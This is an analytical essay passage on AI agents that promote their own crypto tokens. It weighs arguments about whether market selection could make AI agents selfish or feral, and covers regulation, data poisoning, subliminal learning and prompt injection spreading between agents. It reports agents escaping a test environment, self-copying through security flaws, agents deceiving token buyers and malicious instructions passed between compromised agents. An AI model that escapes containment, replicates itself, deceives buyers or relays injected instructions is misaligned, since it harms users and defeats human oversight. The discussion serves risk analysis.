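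Under MiCA, market manipulation also includes taking a position in a crypto asset, praising the asset in the media and profiting from the effect without disclosing the conflict of interest. An agent that promotes its own token comes close to doing this. However, MiCA's market abuse rules cover assets that are traded on a regulated platform or are the subject of an application to trade there, so they may not cover a token that never leaves its bonding curve.

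Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm. The ban covers the effect of such techniques as well as their objective, which could matter for a trait nobody intended. But it also refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, and it is unclear how a court would apply that word to a prompt bred by a program.

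### Would competition make agents selfish?

The warnings about populations of agents go beyond fraud. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition could produce AI agents that people can't control. His argument has five main steps:

1. Many different AI agents will exist, because users will want agents with different goals and constraints.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers will copy, modify or imitate them.
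3. Some agents will spread more than others. Competition will push companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents and check them less, so natural selection may come to matter more than deliberate design.
4. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and the conditions that make cooperation pay in nature probably won't hold between AI and humans.
5. The most influential agents will therefore tend to be selfish. If they are also more capable than people, people could lose control of them.

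Behaviour is "selfish" here if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. One of Hendrycks's examples is a liver fluke that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. The fluke doesn't plan this, but flukes that do it leave more descendants.

To support the fourth step, Hendrycks imagines one company telling its agent never to break the law and another telling its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and has extra options, so it should usually do better. But extra options don't always help, since GPT-6 Astra earned the most in the Vending-Bench simulation without lying to anyone.

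Token-bearing agents fit the early steps of Hendrycks's argument better than the last one. Operators vary and copy the agents' prompts, and buyers may reward agents for appearing useful when they aren't, which is one of the traits Hendrycks expects to spread. But companies don't let an agent set their strategy because its memecoin did well, so a population of agents selected by token price could cheat many buyers without gaining any influence over a power grid or an army.

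Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think danger could come earlier. In a passage Boudry quotes, they argue that the ability to evolve greater complexity may be a more important threshold than human-level intelligence, since organisms much simpler than people can do great harm. They also point out that selection acts at several stages. A company may train a model to be docile, and a platform or market may then favour the versions that are most engaging or best at evading filters. Token markets would be one later stage. Imperfect attempts at control can make matters worse, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

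### Domestication and its limits

Boudry and Friederich reply that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian spaces", which place evolving populations along several dimensions. According to their abstract in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the more that intelligent planning directs a process, the less typically Darwinian it becomes. AI developers can deliberately select for the traits they want, as dog breeders do, and they may well want obedience. They still accept in *The Selfish Machine* that advanced AI could be a grave danger if it "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

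On this view, the test of domestication is who controls reproduction. Boudry notes in an essay for Human Progress that, by this test, house cats are only partly domesticated. He adds that people bred some dogs for aggression towards other animals, so domestication gives breeders what they want, which isn't always harmless.

In July 2026, Boudry published a letter in PNAS under the title *Domesticated, Not Feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thought that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had exaggerated how close it was. Müller and colleagues gave several answers:

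- When the possible harm includes the collapse of society, regulators shouldn't wait for certainty.
- Breeders of complex AI can test only its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures.
- An AI system that deceives people gains leverage over them, which could help it to reproduce.
- In tests, AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions and by exploiting security flaws.

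In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, and blames it for deaths from air pollution in countries that avoided nuclear power. He adds that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour, without knowing anything about genes. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree more about how urgent the threat is than about what to do.

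In the same month, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This shows that developers can fail to contain agents, but containment is a separate problem from evolution, because an escaped agent doesn't evolve unless it leaves modified copies.

Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao reject Hendrycks's diagnosis of selfishness without denying the danger, as the title of their 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science* shows: *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*. The arithmetic experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues gives their position some independent support. Its agents became useless in the market that charged for length, though none of them could have known that short answers were rewarded. Pilgrim and colleagues say the result resembles selfish behaviour in Hendrycks's sense, but knowing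 that accuracy and length are correlated helps to predict it in a way that calling it selfish doesn't.

### Which side do token markets support?

Operators control most copying of token-bearing agents, so these agents are domesticated by Boudry's test. Even Spore.fun's agents, which reproduced according to a rule, were closer to domesticated than wild, because their developers could switch them off.

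Boudry's other reasons for reassurance apply less well to token markets. He argues that having many breeders makes AI less likely to converge on one dangerous type, because different people will breed for different traits, as they have with dogs. But operators who select on token price all use the same measure, so they could all end up favouring agents that are good at gathering a crowd. The agents' personalities might still vary, because different personalities suit different audiences.

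Boudry also writes that a language model in use has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works. That is usually true of the model, but an agent can reproduce because its deception worked, if buyers believe its false announcement and push its token past the price for reproduction. Spore.fun's rules allowed this, though Hu and Rong don't report that it happened. Boudry would still require deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and Spore.fun produced only 13 descendants.

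The point about rare failures is stronger for these agents than for dogs. Suppose an agent does something disastrous in one reply out of 10,000. At 140 replies a day, roughly the rate of Spore.fun's original agent, it has an 82% chance of getting through a two-week trial without a disaster. If its operator then makes 1,000 copies, they will cause about 14 disasters a day. An operator who looks only at the token's price may still not notice.

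*Autogenic Transitions in Individuality* (Rainey, 2026) classes current language models as systems that persist without descent, since developers retrain and update them but they don't reproduce independently. An agent's prompt can still have descendants, so selection on price can change the instructions that operators give to a model, but it can't make the model more intelligent unless a developer trains on the results.

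Token markets support Boudry's view that the danger is not near, because there have been few generations, people have done most of the copying, and the models came from companies that trained them to be helpful. Token markets also support Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's account of how control can weaken, because everyone involved can be making deliberate choices without anyone choosing which traits spread.

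### Selection among competing agents

Hammond and colleagues treat selection pressure as one of seven risk factors in systems with many agents. They suggest that competition could favour aggression, dishonesty or spite, especially when selection depends on relative performance. Agents that compete for the same buyers are in roughly that position. If buyers have $10,000 to spend, an agent can gain by discrediting another agent's token as well as by praising its own. This is a conjecture, but an observer could test it by counting how often token-bearing agents attack each other.

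Competition can also improve abilities that nobody set out to improve. Hammond and colleagues describe simulated agents that learned to use objects as tools through repeated games of hide and seek, because each side had to adapt to the other. Agents and snipers might similarly cause each other to adapt, although at Spore.fun the developers made the changes for the agents.

The same selection rule can have different effects on different models. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language model agents play a game in which they could give each other resources. After each of ten generations, the best-performing half survived and passed on advice to newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those based on GPT-4o, and showed no reliable trend among those based on Gemini 1.5. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the experiment had no control without selection,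 so the changes could come from how each model tends to write new strategies. Either way, the choice of model may matter as much as the market's rules.

### How selected traits could spread

#### Money for more computing

At Spore.fun, token proceeds paid for agents' computing and helped launch their offspring, so this part of the mechanism has been observed. It is still conjecture that richer agents then become fitter.

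At $15 a day, the allowance in the OpenLife experiment, the average of about $150 in fees per Clawnch token would keep an agent running for ten days. The $114,000 in the original Spore.fun agent's wallet would last almost 21 years. An agent could also use the money to run on a larger model, post more often or buy its own token. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that a larger model might make the agent more persuasive and more accurate, while buying its own token would only raise the token's price.

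Wealth can also protect an agent from selection. An agent with 20 years of funding doesn't need to please buyers next week, so it could keep running with traits the market no longer rewards. If it can still copy itself, those traits will persist in its copies too.

#### Text that trains other models

One model's text has already shaped another in this market. Andy Ayrey trained Truth Terminal partly on his conversations with Claude, before the agent had any connection with a token. The posts of successful agents with tokens may in turn influence later models, but this is still conjecture.

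Those posts would be a tiny part of the training data. If the original Spore.fun agent's 17,214 posts averaged 40 tokens (words or parts of words) each, they would equal about one 22-millionth of the more than 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3. The number of posts alone is therefore unlikely to have much effect, unless thousands of agents write in the same style.

Small amounts of text can change a model's behavior in special cases. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious training documents were enough to make models of various sizes produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The researchers had written the documents to cause that specific behavior, which is very different from a general taste for hype.

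*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. The researchers told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on the lists, and that copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models were built on different base models. If a developer trained a model on the output of successful agents that ran on the same model, it might pick up traits that nobody could see in the text. Nobody seems to have tested this with agents selected by price.

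*The Sterile Society* offers a broader theory, also conjectural, about AI and online culture in general. In this theory, engaging content becomes the input for the next round of optimisation, and everything gradually grows more alike.

#### Fewer kinds of agent

Copying made agents less diverse in the laboratory. In Pilgrim and colleagues' harshest market, the final agents usually all descended from one founder. Outside the laboratory, developers share software such as ElizaOS, but nobody has measured whether the prompts of token-bearing agents are becoming more alike.

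Similarity among agents wouldn't by itself show that buyers caused it. *Dynamics of Collective Creativity in AI Art Competitions* found that people who remixed each other's AI-generated pictures converged on certain styles, including a dominant style of portrait. The study couldn't separate the effect of people's choices from that of the image models' tendencies. It also found more novelty in competitions with more participants, so a large population may take longer to converge.

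Similar agents tend to fail together. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 5% chance of falling for a new trick that empties their wallets. If their weaknesses are independent, about 50 will lose their money. If they all share one prompt and respond identically, there is a 95% chance that none will fall for it and a 5% chance that all will. The average loss is the same, but in the second case a thief who finds the right message can rob the whole population.

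Such a message could also spread by itself. Hammond and colleagues describe a laboratory attack by Lee and Tiwari (2024) in which compromised agents passed malicious instructions on to other agents. If each compromised agent passed it to one new agent per step, the message would reach a million agents in 20 steps. Token-bearing agents seem especially exposed, since they have to read messages from strangers and many control money.

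### What limits the spread

A token-bearing agent depends on several companies. A social network can close its account, a hosting company can stop its server, and its model provider can refuse to serve it. An operator can avoid relying on a model provider by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but the agent still needs a computer and an audience.

Boudry expects any feral AI to turn out like computer viruses, which have spent decades in an arms race with security software without causing a lasting catastrophe. Unlike a virus, which takes computing power without permission, a token-funded agent pays for it. A hosting company has an obvious reason to remove a virus, but it may need a complaint or a court order before it removes a paying agent.

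Hammond and colleagues cite a simulation by Wang and Wellman (2020) of spoofing, in which a trader places misleading orders to move a price. The spoofer could adapt to evade increasingly good detectors, but doing so made its orders less effective. Imperfect enforcement might therefore favour agents that are harder to catch but do less damage. The simulation did not include language models, and an agent that deceives people in conversation may not face the same trade-off.

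The market's limited money is probably the strongest constraint. If each agent costs $15 a day to run, all the fees that agents on Clawnch had earned by early February 2026 would keep only about 240 of them running for a year, even if they shared the money evenly. Cheaper computing or another boom would raise that number. But if demand falls by 90% and costs stay the same, new fees will support only a tenth as many agents, however well they write.

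If demand collapsed, agents would stop reproducing, but their operators would keep what they had collected. An operator whose agent no longer covers its costs may still have an account with 50,000 followers, a tested prompt and a list of people who buy on impulse. The operator could then make more money by selling these to a fraudster than by launching another token.
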